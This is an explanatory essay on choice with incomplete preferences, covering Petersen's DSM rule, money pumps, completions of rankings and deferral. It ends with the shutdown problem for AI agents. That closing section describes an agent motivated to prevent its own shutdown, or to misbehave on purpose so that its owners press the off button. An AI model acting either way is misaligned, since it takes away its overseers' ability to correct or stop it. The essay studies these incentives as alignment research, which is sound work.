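In the souring tree, she strikes out "swap, then take A-" at the first step because A beats it. She can still keep A, or swap and keep B. If she swaps, at the second step she chooses between A- and B. She prefers neither, so both pass the comparison with what is now available. But A- is worse than A, which she could have kept, so the fourth step removes it. She has to keep B, although she can't compare it with A-.

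Her past has determined her choice. A friend with the same preferences and the same two options, A- and B, could take either if she had never been offered A.

Agent C can also reach the second step of the souring tree, where it keeps B without needing to remember its earlier choice. It would have swapped A for B only if it ranked B at least as high as A, and since it ranks A above A-, it must also rank B above A-. Agent I doesn't rank B above A-, so to avoid A- it needs a record of what it passed up, or at least of its plan. If it forgot both and tossed a fair coin at each step, it would end up with A- a quarter of the time.

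### What the theorems guarantee

Petersen calls an agent "opportunistic" if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. He proves that DSM makes an agent opportunistic separately for different styles of planning, because the result could depend on how the agent looks ahead.

A naive chooser picks a plan it finds acceptable at each node and may reconsider at the next. If it uses DSM and knows the decision tree, any plan it finds acceptable now will stay acceptable as it carries the plan out, and any plan it finds acceptable later was acceptable from the start. It can therefore reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. This also holds when some branches depend on chance, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That condition fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later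 choice and uses the prediction to decide what to put in a box.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the tree, predicting what it would actually do at each later node. When several options tie at a node, it solves the rest of the problem for each one and compares the solutions. With DSM, this method also works when someone is predicting the agent. The abstract of Petersen's talk *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps* says that ordinary maximality combined with backward induction is not enough, even for an agent with no cycles in its preferences.

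A resolute chooser settles on a plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else. It is the easiest kind of agent to protect from ending up worse off, since it never carries out a plan that it considered worse than another when it chose. But it may have to act against its preferences at the time, for instance by repaying a favour it would now rather not repay. DSM never requires this, because if the agent prefers one option to everything else still available, it rules out the others before it considers the past.

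The agent's earlier choices also can't leave it without a permissible plan. If its preferences are transitive and it has followed DSM since the first node of a known tree, it prefers no plan that was available at that node to the one it is following, so that plan always remains permissible.

Petersen developed this work into a paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. It covers the simpler case of transitive preferences and, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, looks for the most permissive rule of this kind. That is the right goal if the aim is to keep gaps, because a much stricter rule could also avoid every money pump but would leave the agent fewer arbitrary picks.

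### Is a forgone option a reason?

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book on money-pump arguments, thinks Thornley's kind of rule fails at the second step of the souring tree. There, the graduate is choosing between A- and B, neither of which is better than the other. She could have had A, but she can't have it now, so Gustafsson thinks it should not affect her choice. He is defending decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational agent treats the rest of a tree as it would if the tree had started there. He adds that she may remember A perfectly well and still have no reason to care about it.

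Thornley replies that the graduate uses her earlier options only to break a tie. A resolute chooser might give up something she prefers in order to stick to her plan, but the graduate doesn't, because she has no preference between A- and B. She has to choose somehow, and going by what she passed up is as good a way as flipping a coin.

This shows only that she may let her past decide, not that she must. If a tie-break needs no justification, she may also flip a coin, which will sometimes give her A-. That is a gap in the reply for a person asking what rationality requires. It matters less to someone designing an AI agent, because the designer chooses the tie-breaking rule, and a rule that never throws away 500 dollars is plainly better for the designer's purposes than one that sometimes does. Thornley similarly asks what advanced artificial agents will in fact do, not what rationality demands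 of them. Gustafsson sees no reason why artificial agents would be less likely than others to look only at consequences.

Gustafsson also points out that an agent can avoid these money pumps by having complete preferences, so wanting to avoid them isn't by itself a reason to adopt a rule like Thornley's. He is right, as agent C shows. The pumps give no reason to want gaps, but DSM shows that someone who wants gaps for another reason can have them without accepting dominated outcomes.

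*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines the wider argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit them. Bales rejects the argument as it stands, but in a footnote he suspects that the part about completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how such systems behave. He notes that Thornley was asking a different question, whether they will really decide by maximising expected utility. On a single tree the two questions are close, since Thornley grants that an agent avoiding a money pump acts as if it had completed its preferences. In the souring tree, the graduate's behaviour fits someone who ranks A and B equally and both above A-.

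### The holiday puzzle

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley (a different Bradley from the one above) tries to show that letting the past break the tie is rational and not merely allowed. The paper starts from a puzzle by Brian Hedden. On Monday you put 50 dollars into one of two boxes, one holding tickets for a safari and the other tickets for a scuba-diving trip. On Tuesday you take one box. You can't compare the two holidays, and adding 50 dollars to one doesn't make you prefer it.

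Suppose you put the money in the safari box. On Tuesday you have a choice between a safari with 50 dollars and a scuba trip without it, and you have no preference. But if you take the scuba trip, you have thrown away 50 dollars, since you could have put the money in that box. Three claims that each look plausible can't all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- It is permissible to take any option to which you prefer no available alternative.
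- It is impermissible to take the box without the money.

Hedden seems to reject the last claim and accept that you may leave the money behind. Others, including Adam Elga, reject the first. Seamus Bradley rejects the second. In his view, preferences determine what you should do only when some option is at least as good as all the others. When no option is, you need a procedure for picking. He holds that some procedures are more rational than others, and that a rational one favours the box with the money.

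The procedure works through commitments. Asserting something commits you to what follows from it, whether or not you have thought of the consequences. In the same way, putting the money in the safari box commits you to taking that box, even if you never consciously planned to. Bradley argues that you should honour the commitment on Tuesday because you have to take one box or the other and have no preference that counts against honouring it. A general policy of honouring such commitments is useful, just as regular exercise is useful even if no single workout matters much.

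Bradley can therefore answer separability by accepting that your past is irrelevant when you choose on the basis of preferences, and denying this only when you pick. Gustafsson's principle makes no such exception, so the dispute is over whether picking should be one. Bradley leaves open how strongly a commitment counts, and allows that it might be a weak consideration that others could outweigh. A designer who wants a guarantee against dominated outcomes would have to make the commitment binding.

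He also discusses philosophers, including Sarah Moss, who would bind the agent more tightly. On their view, when you decide between things you can't compare, you make up your mind by adopting one completion of your preferences, and you act on it. You would then take the safari box on Tuesday because you now preferred the safari with the money to the scuba trip without it. Bradley objects that this requires a larger change of attitude than is needed. It also makes the agent much more like agent C, because if the adopted completion lasts, the agent will keep using it to choose between holidays after this one.

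### How much a pick has to settle

Avoiding a dominated outcome restricts the agent's choices to different degrees in these three problems. In the holiday puzzle, Monday's pick settles Tuesday's choice whichever box gets the money. In the souring tree, the first pick settles the second choice only if the graduate swaps. In the sweetening tree, she has to swap, but she is then free to take A+ or B.

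A commenter on Petersen's post objected that even in the sweetening tree something is distorting the agent's choice, because A+ affects its first move. The graduate has no preference between A and B, yet she never keeps A, even when she goes on to take B. Petersen agreed that the agent behaves this way, but answered that its incomplete preferences already account for it, since they let us predict only that it won't end up with A. A complete ranking with A+ level with B gives the same prediction in this tree, but it also implies that she would always take B if offered only A and B, which her actual preferences don't imply.

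In the souring tree, too, the first pick binds less than a ranking would. Suppose job A pays 50,000 dollars a year, and the graduate swaps it for B, knowing from the start what the employer will offer next. If the new offer is 49,500 dollars, she has to keep B. If it is 50,000 or 50,500 dollars, she may take it or keep B, because nothing she passed up was better than either.

By passing up A, the agent has set a minimum for later offers of the same job, but it has not ranked the job against B. If the designer of another agent, C, had ranked B above the job at 50,000 dollars, C would have to keep B if offered that salary again. If the designer had also ranked B above the job at 50,500 dollars, C would have to turn down that offer too.

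## A series of choices: can one complete ranking reproduce the behaviour?

It is easy to find a complete ranking that fits a single choice by the graduate. But that ranking also implies what she would choose from other sets of offers, and it may be wrong about those choices. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader asked Petersen for a case in which no agent with complete preferences would act as an agent with incomplete preferences does. Petersen gave two, one with separate choices and one with a sequence of choices.

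### Two sets of job offers

Suppose the employer near the graduate's family also adds 500 dollars a year, which turns B into B+. She prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and has a gap between either version of A and either version of B. She may take A+ or B from {A, A+, B}, and A+ or B+ from {A+, B, B+}.

A complete ranking that allows both A+ and B to be chosen from {A, A+, B} must rank them equally. Since B+ is better than B, it must then also be better than A+. As Petersen points out, this ranking predicts that the agent will always take B+ from {A+, B, B+}, when she might take A+. Ranking A+ equally with B+ corrects that prediction, but it also puts A+ above B, so the ranking wrongly predicts that she will never take B from {A, A+, B}.

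| Preferences | May take from {A, A+, B} | May take from {A+, B, B+} |
|---|---|---|
| Hers, with gaps | A+ or B | A+ or B+ |
| A+ level with B | A+ or B | B+ |
| A+ level with B+ | A+ | A+ or B+ |
| A and A+ both above B+ | A+ | A+ |
| B and B+ both above A+ | B | B+ |

Her preferences over the four jobs have 13 completions. None of them reproduces her choices from both sets, because it would have to rank A+ equal to both B and B+.

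This argument concerns what she may take, but Wentworth wanted to know what an agent with gaps actually does. Her actual choices can also be inconsistent with every completion. Suppose she takes B from {A, A+, B} and A+ from {A+, B, B+}. A complete ranking that fits both choices must rank B at least as high as A+, and A+ at least as high as B+. It must therefore rank B at least as high as B+, but she prefers B+ to B. If she tosses a fair coin each time, she makes this pair of choices with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Agent C never makes both choices, whichever completion its designer installs.

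The two choices have to be separate, for example because two copies of one agent each face one set of offers. A single agent that foresaw both choices, and would keep both jobs, could do better by taking A+ from the first set and B+ from the second. It would then have B+ instead of B, so DSM rules the pattern out.

### Two holidays

In Petersen's other example, the agent foresees both choices and keeps what it picks each time. To illustrate with the holidays from Hedden's puzzle, let A be a safari and B a scuba-diving trip, and let a plus sign mean that 50 dollars in cash is added. A traveller chooses between A and B+ this summer, and between A+ and B next summer.

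Petersen assumes that the agent doesn't care about the order of the two items. One pair of holidays is at least as good as another if the traveller can match them up so that each holiday in the first pair is at least as good as its partner in the second.

| This summer | Next summer | What she gets | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | Two safaris and 50 dollars | Nothing |
| A | B | One of each holiday | B+, then A+ |
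| B+ | A+ | One of each holiday and 100 dollars | Nothing |
| B+ | B | Two scuba trips and 50 dollars | Nothing |

Three of the four pairs are maximal. If an observer models her as indifferent between A and B+, then A+ must be better than B, since A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B. The model therefore predicts that she will never take B next summer, which wrongly excludes the two scuba trips.

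No other complete ranking of the four options works either. A ranking leaves next summer's choice open only if A+ and B are tied. B+ then ranks above A, which settles this summer's choice. A complete ranking of single holidays can therefore allow at most two of the three maximal pairs, although for each pair there is a ranking that leads to it. Ranking both scuba trips above both safaris, for example, leads to B+ and then B.

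A complete ranking of pairs does better. It can put the three maximal pairs level and the remaining pair below them, which allows exactly what the traveller's own preferences allow. But suppose next summer's scuba trip also comes with 50 dollars. The ranking had put two scuba trips with 50 dollars in total level with two safaris, so it must put two scuba trips with 100 dollars above the safaris. This rules out the two safaris, which the traveller may still take, so the problem with ranking single holidays recurs with pairs.

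### Ranking whole histories

The commenter accepted that gaps in preferences help to predict an agent's behaviour, but not that they help to design a better agent. Petersen had said that one can rationalise any decision in several ways after the fact. If one of those ways is always a complete ranking, the commenter replied in the thread under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, "let's just build that complete agent."

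How well this works depends on what the designers want to reproduce. If they want a single history, meaning one finished course of action, a complete ranking can always reproduce it, however large the tree is, as long as the agent knows the tree. The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any ranking with gaps but no cycles extends to a complete one. For a finite set, the designers can put an option that no other option beats at the top, then choose the next from the remainder in the same way, and continue until none are left, keeping options that the agent ranks as equal together. No option ends up below one that it beats. The designers can start with any unbeaten option, including the plan that the agent followed.

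The designers may instead want to reproduce a policy for one tree, including everything the agent might have done there. They then have to rank all the maximal plans equally, as with the three pairs of holidays. This agent has complete preferences but must still pick among tied plans, so the designers have not made the arbitrary choice in advance.

The hardest task is to reproduce the agent's choices across all possible sets of options. A ranking of outcomes can't do this even for the four jobs. A ranking of histories can, if each history includes what the agent turned down. "Two safaris, when the alternative next summer was B" and "two safaris, when the alternative next summer was B+" are then different histories and can be ranked differently.

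One such ranking gives a score of 1 to every history in which the agent follows a plan that DSM permits, and 0 to every other history. An agent that maximises this score may do exactly what agent I may do. But to compute the score, its program has to use the original preferences, with their gaps, to work out which plans DSM permits. So in this case, building the complete agent means building agent I and adding a scoring function.

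This ranking also separates histories with the same final outcome, since two safaris and 50 dollars are the same outcome whatever the traveller turned down. As with the mule's plan for rain and dry weather, a ranking this fine can't show that an agent with complete preferences over final outcomes would have behaved the same way.

Designers could avoid using the original preferences by writing out a verdict for every set of options. The four jobs would need 11 verdicts, one for each set of at least two jobs, whereas Agent I needs only two strict preferences, A+ over A and B+ over B, and a rule for using them. Twenty jobs would need 1,048,555 verdicts, before counting sequences of choices.

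A ranking of histories can also be very short, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. But nobody can write that ranking down until the agent has finished, so it predicts nothing. The preferences with gaps give a prediction for each of the 11 sets of jobs, though often only that the agent will pick one of two options.

### Is only a tie-breaker missing?

A more practical argument for complete preferences is that, for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, designers could build an equally capable and usually simpler agent without gaps, even if it didn't behave in exactly the same way.

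The claim about capability holds for avoiding losses, and agent C is often simpler, since it can store one number for each job. But avoiding losses and being simple are not enough if designers want a pattern of choices that only gaps can produce, as in some proposals for the shutdown problem.

According to a related argument, an agent with gaps in its preferences lacks only a function that breaks ties, and adding any such function would make it an expected utility maximiser. On this view, the choice of function makes little difference because the agent was almost indifferent between the tied options.

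If the graduate were almost indifferent, a small raise would settle the matter. In the sweetening test it doesn't, which contradicts the claim about near-indifference. Her career also depends on which tie-breaker is chosen.

The claim that every tie-breaker produces a maximiser is also false. Suppose the graduate receives the offers in the order B, A, A+, B+ and takes whichever maximal offer arrived first. From {A, A+, B} she takes B. From {A+, B, B+} she takes A+, because B+ beats B and A+ arrived before B+. These are the two choices that no completion can explain together, and her rule for making them involves no randomness.

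If she chooses between two jobs at a time, she picks B over A+, A+ over B+, and B+ over B, so her choices form a circle. A tie-breaker completes her preferences only if the choices it produces, combined with her strict preferences, form no such circle. Following DSM would stop her from trading round the circle to a loss in a decision tree she knows, but it would not make her choices across separate trees fit a single ranking.

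Random picks across many sets of offers rarely match a single complete ranking. Nine of the 11 sets contain at least one version of each job, and each of these has exactly two maximal offers. If an agent tosses a fair coin once for each of these sets, there are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns of choice. The six completions without ties each produce one pattern. Completions with ties allow another 32 because they leave some picks open. The probability that some complete ranking fits all the agent's choices is therefore 38/512, or about 7%.

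### An option that no weighting selects

Szpilrajn's result guarantees that each maximal option tops some ranking, but the ranking may not be one that a designer would think of building. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good by both functions and better by at least one. The agent has three options:

| Option | First function | Second function | Weighted sum, with weight w on the first |
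|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 3w |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3w |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three are maximal, since X and Y each do worse than Z by one of the functions. A designer who wants a complete ranking might use a weighted sum of the two functions, with a weight w between 0 and 1. One of X and Y then scores 3w and the other 3 − 3w. Whatever w is, at least one of these scores is 1.5 or more, so the weighted sum never selects Z. To make the agent choose Z, the designer needs a different formula, such as scoring each option by its lower value, which gives Z a score of 1 and the others 0.

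Lotteries can remove the difference. A fair coin toss between X and Y has an average of 1.5 under each function. An agent that judges lotteries by their average under each function prefers this toss to Z, so Z is no longer maximal when the toss is available. More generally, if such an agent can choose any lottery over a finite set of options, every maximal lottery has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. A weighted sum can therefore match whatever the agent does in any one such problem.

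Even so, the weighted sum may not remove the arbitrary pick. To allow the fair coin toss, the designer has to set w at exactly 1/2, which gives X, Y and every lottery between them the same score of 1.5, and the agent still has to break that tie. If X then improves slightly, from (3, 0) to (3.1, 0), the agent with equal weights will always take it, while the agent with gaps in its preferences may still take Y or toss the coin. The designer could restore the tie by lowering w to about 0.492, but would have to adjust it again whenever the options changed.

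The case for the coin toss also depends on how the agent ranks gambles. Neither X nor Y is better than Z, so an agent that prefers the toss is in the same odd position as Lederman's Mira with her coin flip. Stochastic dominance, a weaker principle that Francis and Gustafsson discuss in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), doesn't favour the toss. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every standard of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some standard. Choosing Z is certain to give an outcome at least as good as Z, while the toss has no chance of doing so. An agent that follows only this principle can keep choosing Z, which an agent maximising a weighted sum will never choose.

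Repeating the choice can have the same effect as tossing the coin. Suppose the agent chooses from X, Y and Z in each of 100 rounds, knows this in advance, and adds up its payoffs separately under each function. If its plan includes Z twice, replacing the two Zs with one X and one Y raises the total for those two rounds from 2 to 3 under both functions. A maximal plan therefore includes Z at most once, however many rounds there are. Looking ahead makes the agent behave much more like one that maximises a weighted sum, even though its preferences haven't changed.

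### What choices reveal about gaps

An observer who doesn't know an agent's preferences has to infer them from its choices, and a single choice usually doesn't show whether those preferences are incomplete. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) study what an observer can learn from the choices of a whole population, assuming only that nobody takes an option when they prefer another available one.

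Suppose 60% of voters choose one candidate and 40% choose her rival. If every voter had complete preferences and none were indifferent, 60% would prefer her. But if preferences can be incomplete, some or all of her voters might have been unable to compare the two, so the share who prefer her could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Likewise, at most 40% prefer the rival.

To learn more, Beresteanu and Rigotti look for something that affects people's choices but not their preferences. The order of names on a ballot may be one example. Suppose the woman gets 60% where her name comes first and 55% where it comes second, and the voters in both places have the same mix of preferences. Anyone who prefers her votes for her in either position, so at most 55% prefer her. By the same reasoning, at most 40% prefer her rival. That leaves at least 5% who prefer neither.

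Ohio varies the order of candidates' names on the ballot from precinct to precinct. Beresteanu and Rigotti used precinct results from Lorain County for two 2018 state Supreme Court races, in which the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. The order of names had a noticeable but small effect on their bounds. More than 20% of those who went to the polls didn't vote in these races, which may partly reflect gaps in their preferences, though some may just not have cared who won.

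They also show that making an option more attractive can reduce how often people choose it, which can't happen if everyone's preferences are complete. If both employers' offers remain maximal after one employer raises its pay, the graduates' preferences still allow more of them to pick the other job.

The ballot evidence has a weakness as a test for gaps, because an indifferent voter could also follow the order of names. Beresteanu and Rigotti, like many economists, treat exact indifference as too unlikely to matter. Their main model also can't describe the graduate. It gives each option a range of utilities, and a person prefers one option to another only if its lowest utility is above the other's highest. If A+ lies wholly above A, and B+ lies wholly above B, then A+ must lie wholly above B or B+ must lie wholly above A. The graduate, however, has a gap between A+ and B and another between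 B+ and A. But the bounds for two candidates don't depend on this model, because they need only the assumption that nobody takes an option they like less.

Developers can test an AI agent more directly than researchers can test voters. They can give copies of the same agent separate choices, change the order of the options and the random seed, and then improve one option at a time. Suppose some copies take B over A+, others take A+ over B, and every copy takes B+ over B. No complete ranking of the three jobs allows all these choices. Occasional mistakes could explain the split between A+ and B in an agent with complete preferences, but they should also lead some copies to take B over B+.

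A negative result proves much less. An agent that has the graduate's preferences and breaks every tie in favour of the meaningful job will take that job whenever either version is on offer, and the better-paid version if both are. An agent that ranks the four jobs A+, A, B+, B, from best to worst, makes the same choice from every set of them, so no test confined to choices among these jobs can tell the two agents apart.

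## Options that appear after the agent is built: what waiting can gain

Until now, someone could have listed all the graduate's options before she chose. Suppose instead that she turns down job A for job B, and a month later A's employer offers her the job again at 500 dollars a year less (A-). She has to choose between A- and B, and her plan doesn't cover this choice because she didn't foresee it.

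If the graduate had given the letter a 10% chance of coming, she would have had a plan for it, and its arrival would only have told her which branch of the tree she was on. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses "unawareness" for cases like hers, in which the agent gives a continuation no probability at all, and what looked like the end of a branch turns out to be another choice. Petersen's argument that agents who know their tree are untrammelled relies on their having picked a plan for every contingency, so it doesn't apply to the graduate, who picked between A and B and now faces a separate choice between A- and B.

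### Surprises with and without new outcomes

Some surprises add choices without adding outcomes. Suppose the graduate first sees A, A- and B. DSM excludes A-, because A is better, and she takes B. She then discovers that she can keep B or switch to A or A-. DSM still permits her to end up with A or B, but not A-. If nothing on the original list was better than an option, nothing on a later list drawn from the same outcomes can be better either. Petersen proves that when no new outcomes appear, any options the agent could pick between at the start remain permissible for as long as they are available.

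The letter does bring a new outcome, because A- was not on offer when she chose between A and B. If she applied DSM from scratch to A- and B, she could take A-, ending up with a worse version of the job she had turned down. Petersen therefore extends the rule to Global DSM, which attaches the new tree to the old one at the point the agent has reached and excludes any option that is worse than something the agent knew it could have had. The graduate must then keep B, because A- is worse than A, which she knew she could have had.

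Petersen accepts that this is trammelling. When the agent foresees the offer of A-, she excludes it at the start, so her later choice rules out no permissible option. In this case, however, A- and B would both be permissible if she had no history, and given her history, only one of them is.

Under the rule, only the options she knowingly gave up count. Suppose she had taken A and learned afterwards that B would have led to an offer of A+. She would have missed something better, but so could an agent with complete preferences that ranked A and B equally. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen says that an agent can be entirely wrong about its tree, even giving zero probability to events that then happen, but its mistakes will still come from its beliefs, not from the gaps in its preferences.

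### How much of a gap can close

Each letter excludes one salary, so a long series of letters can exclude many. Suppose the employer offering A can pay any salary up to 60,000 dollars, and the graduate has no preference between that job and B at any of these salaries. She has already turned down 50,000 dollars. The letters arrive in the order shown, each one unexpected, and she keeps B every time.

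| Salary in the letter | May she accept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 49,500 | No | She gave up 50,000 |
| 52,000 | Yes | She has given up nothing better |
| 51,000 | No | She gave up 52,000 |
| 60,000 | Yes | She has given up nothing better |
| 59,500 | No | She gave up 60,000 |
| 60,000 again | Yes | No higher salary exists |

Each time she turns down a higher salary, she raises the minimum she may accept later. But she may always accept 60,000, because she can never have turned down anything better.

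Petersen generalises this using comparability classes. A comparability class is a set of outcomes that the agent can compare with each other but not with any outcome outside the set. The graduate has two classes, one containing job A at every possible salary and the other containing B. Petersen proves that the agent's choice is guaranteed to stay arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. These include the best outcome in each class, so whenever all of those are available, the agent can pick any of them, whatever it has done before.

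The theorem sets a minimum on how many options stay open, but it doesn't limit how many the agent can lose. If salaries run from 40,000 to 60,000 dollars in steps of 500, there are 41 of them, and the graduate can lose 40. Petersen's description of trammelling as "bounded above by the number of comparability classes" is therefore not quite what the theorem establishes. He proves the results about unforeseen options in the post, and refers readers to his final paper for the precise versions of his other results.

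The options that stay open may not reveal a gap either. Once the graduate has turned down job A at 60,000 dollars, her later choices fit a complete ranking in which B is equal to A at that salary and better than A at any lower one. The sweetening test can't distinguish her from an agent with that ranking, because no better version of A exists and her history rules out all the worse ones. The theorem guarantees that she will still have to pick between options, but an agent that is indifferent between two options also has to pick.

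### What the results assume

Petersen assumes that preferences are transitive. Suppose instead that the graduate preferred A to A- and A- to B, but had no preference between A and B. She might take B over A and then be offered A-. Keeping B would be a mistake, since A- is better, but switching to A- would leave her worse off than if she had kept A. Global DSM would exclude both options. With transitive preferences, she would prefer A to B and would never have taken B.

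He also assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The graduate violates this assumption if she can't compare job A at 50,000 dollars with job B, but would prefer A to B at 500,000. She can then compare the higher offer with each of the other two options, but not those two with each other. Her outcomes therefore don't divide into comparability classes, and the bound doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to Lederman's Mira either, because she will give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. The bound suits preference gaps that no improvement can close. A designer could build an agent with such gaps, but a large enough improvement can often close the gaps in people's ordinary preferences.

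Each class also needs a best outcome. If the employer could always add another 500 dollars, no salary would be safe from exclusion.

Finally, the theorems leave out trees with chance events. Petersen suspects that including them wouldn't change his main conclusions, but chance events can change what the graduate may do. Suppose she had foreseen a 10% chance of the letter. The plan "take B, but switch to A- if the letter comes" then gives her B with probability 0.9 and A- with probability 0.1. Suppose also that she prefers one gamble to another only if its average value is higher under every completion she allows. In one completion, A is worth 10, A- is worth 9 and B is worth 20, so the plan averages 18.9 and is better than A. In another, B is worth only 5, so the plan averages 5.4 and is better than B. She therefore prefers neither A nor B to the plan, and she may take A- if the letter comes.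 She may not follow this plan if she can roll a ten-sided die at the start, because taking A on one number and B on the other nine is better under every completion.

### Extending a ranking that has run out

If agent C took B over A, it handles the letter the same way it handled the souring tree, because its ranking already puts B above A-. In Petersen's model, the agent does not foresee which options will turn up, but it already has preferences over all of them. An agent with a complete ranking of the same outcomes can handle those surprises too.

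Agent C has more trouble with an option its ranking doesn't cover, like the turnips the mule's designer never considered. If the ranking puts hay above water, turnips could go in any of five places, from above hay to below water. The ranking doesn't favour any of these, so the designer or the agent has to choose. If neither has a reason for the choice, agent C has made a late arbitrary pick, which binds it whenever it meets turnips again.

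The designer could avoid this by using a formula instead of a list. A formula that scores food by its calories and water content gives turnips a score as soon as the mule finds them. But the designer has then decided how turnips compare with hay without ever thinking about turnips, and the score will be wrong if turnips matter in a way the formula ignores.

Agent I also needs some preferences about turnips, at least a preference for fresh ones over rotten ones. If its values don't settle how turnips compare with hay, it can leave the two unranked. It still has to pick one when it is hungry, but eating turnips today doesn't commit it to ranking them above hay.

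### When a late pick is worth more

Putting off a choice can be useful even when the options are all known. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one item from it later. She has a preference for flexibility if she considers a set at least as good as any of its subsets. Kreps allowed her to strictly prefer two sets combined to either set alone. That can't happen if she already knows how she will rank the items, because the combined set is then only as good as its best item.

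Suppose a robot mule can go to the hay or the water, and its owner may arrive before it leaves and tell it which she wants. The result is worth 10 to her if the mule goes to the right one and 4 if it goes to the wrong one, and each is equally likely to be right. If the mule goes now, the average value is (10 + 4)/2 = 7, whether it tosses its own coin or follows a toss its designer made at the factory. If the owner is certain to arrive and waiting doesn't reduce these values, waiting is worth 10.

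Let q be the probability that she arrives in time and c the value lost by waiting. If she doesn't come, the mule tosses a coin. Waiting is then worth 10q + 7(1 − q) − c, or 7 + 3q − c. In the table, c is 0.3.

| Chance that the owner arrives | Go now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

If nobody can come and no information can arrive, waiting gains nothing, even when it has no penalty. With q = 0 and c = 0, waiting is worth 7, the same as going now. The owner may just be the person entitled to decide, even if she knows no more about mules than the designer did.

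These values are the owner's, and a gap in the mule's preferences doesn't by itself give it a reason to wait for her. Suppose the mule cares only about hay, water and avoiding delay, and thinks the owner is equally likely to choose either. Tossing a coin now gives it the same chances of hay and water without the delay, so DSM forbids it to wait. To make it wait, the designer has to give it a preference for going where the owner wants. Kraus and Sagi (2002), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, derive a value for flexibility in an agent that can only partly rank its future decisions, but they also have to assume that its choices are consistent over time.

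### Deferring when confidence is low

A designer could also make the agent defer important choices that its preferences don't settle. In *Confidence in preferences*, Hill (2012) proposes that the more important a decision is, the more confident someone should be in the preferences she uses to make it. She should defer when she isn't confident enough in the relevant preferences for a decision of that importance.

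Hill represents a person's confidence in her preferences by a series of nested sets of complete rankings. The smallest set may hold a single ranking, her best guess, though Hill takes no position on whether a rational person must have one. She uses a larger set for a more important decision, and how quickly the sets grow with importance depends on how cautious she is. She relies only on preferences that every ranking in the set shares, and defers the decision if they don't settle it.

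Suppose the graduate's best guess ranks B above A+. When choosing a two-week placement with one of the employers, she follows that guess and picks B. When choosing a career, she considers all five completions of her preferences. They don't all rank A+ and B the same way, so she defers that choice. All five rank A+ above A, so she never has to defer a choice between those two, however important it is.

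Hill's decision-maker is therefore like agent C in small matters, but in large ones she puts off the choice where agent I picks. Whether this helps depends on why her preferences are incomplete. Hill notes that someone may not have settled on her preferences yet, or may see no prospect of ever comparing the options. Waiting can help her settle her preferences in the first case, but if the options will never be comparable, she will face the same pick later.

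Deferring can also amount to a choice. If the graduate already works at B and keeps putting off her answer to the employer offering A, she stays at B. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) uses one model of incomplete preferences to explain both why people defer choices and why they favour what they already have.

### Waiting without gaps

An agent with complete preferences can also gain from waiting if it is unsure what is valuable. A robot mule that maximises the average of the owner's values ranks every gamble, but it will still wait whenever 3q is greater than c, because it doesn't yet know which option is worth 10. Unlike the mule that cares only about hay, water and delay, it has a reason of its own to wait.

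Economists usually explain a preference for flexibility by a person's uncertainty about her future taste, as Sadowski does in *Contingent Preference for Flexibility*. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*, which extends Kreps's analysis, models her as acting as if she had beliefs about a set of possible future preferences, each of them an ordinary expected-utility preference. The objection to fixing a ranking early therefore applies to rankings that don't allow for later information, not to complete preferences as such.

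Surprises don't clearly favour gaps in preferences either. Nehring (1999) links flexibility to unforeseen contingencies, where a person can expect to be surprised and keep her options open without knowing what the surprise will be. If she completely overlooks a possible change in her tastes, a case that *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) includes, she may undervalue waiting. But leaving a gap between hay and water wouldn't help her notice what she had overlooked.

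The two kinds of mule still differ when nobody comes. Suppose the hay improves slightly, so that it is worth 10.2 if it is the right choice and 4.2 if it is the wrong one. The mule that maximises the average now values hay at 7.2 and water at 7, so it always goes to the hay. A mule with a wide enough gap still prefers neither, so it may go to either.

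## The shutdown button: behaviour that needs a gap rather than a pick

A mule's owner is content whether the mule goes to the hay or the water, but an AI agent's owners want it to leave its off switch alone every time, and to do useful work until they switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues posed this as the shutdown problem in 2015. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* sets three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently.

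An agent that earns money has a motive to prevent shutdown, since it can earn nothing afterwards. The opposite motive is also a problem, because an agent that wanted its owners to press the button could behave badly on purpose to make them do it.

### One short trajectory and two long ones

Suppose the agent's owner will shut it down in either June or December. In two long trajectories, the agent runs until December, earning $10,000 in L1 and $8,000 in L2. In a short trajectory, S, it stops in June. The agent must prefer L1 to L2 to be useful for earning money.

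If an agent has complete preferences and prefers L1 to L2, it can be indifferent between S and at most one of them. If it is indifferent between S and L1, it must prefer S to L2, and if it is indifferent between S and L2, it must prefer L1 to S. This is a simple version of one of Thornley's theorems about the shutdown problem. A useful agent has preferences among far more than two long trajectories. If there are 100, all earning different amounts, an agent with complete preferences must have a preference between S and at least 99 of them.

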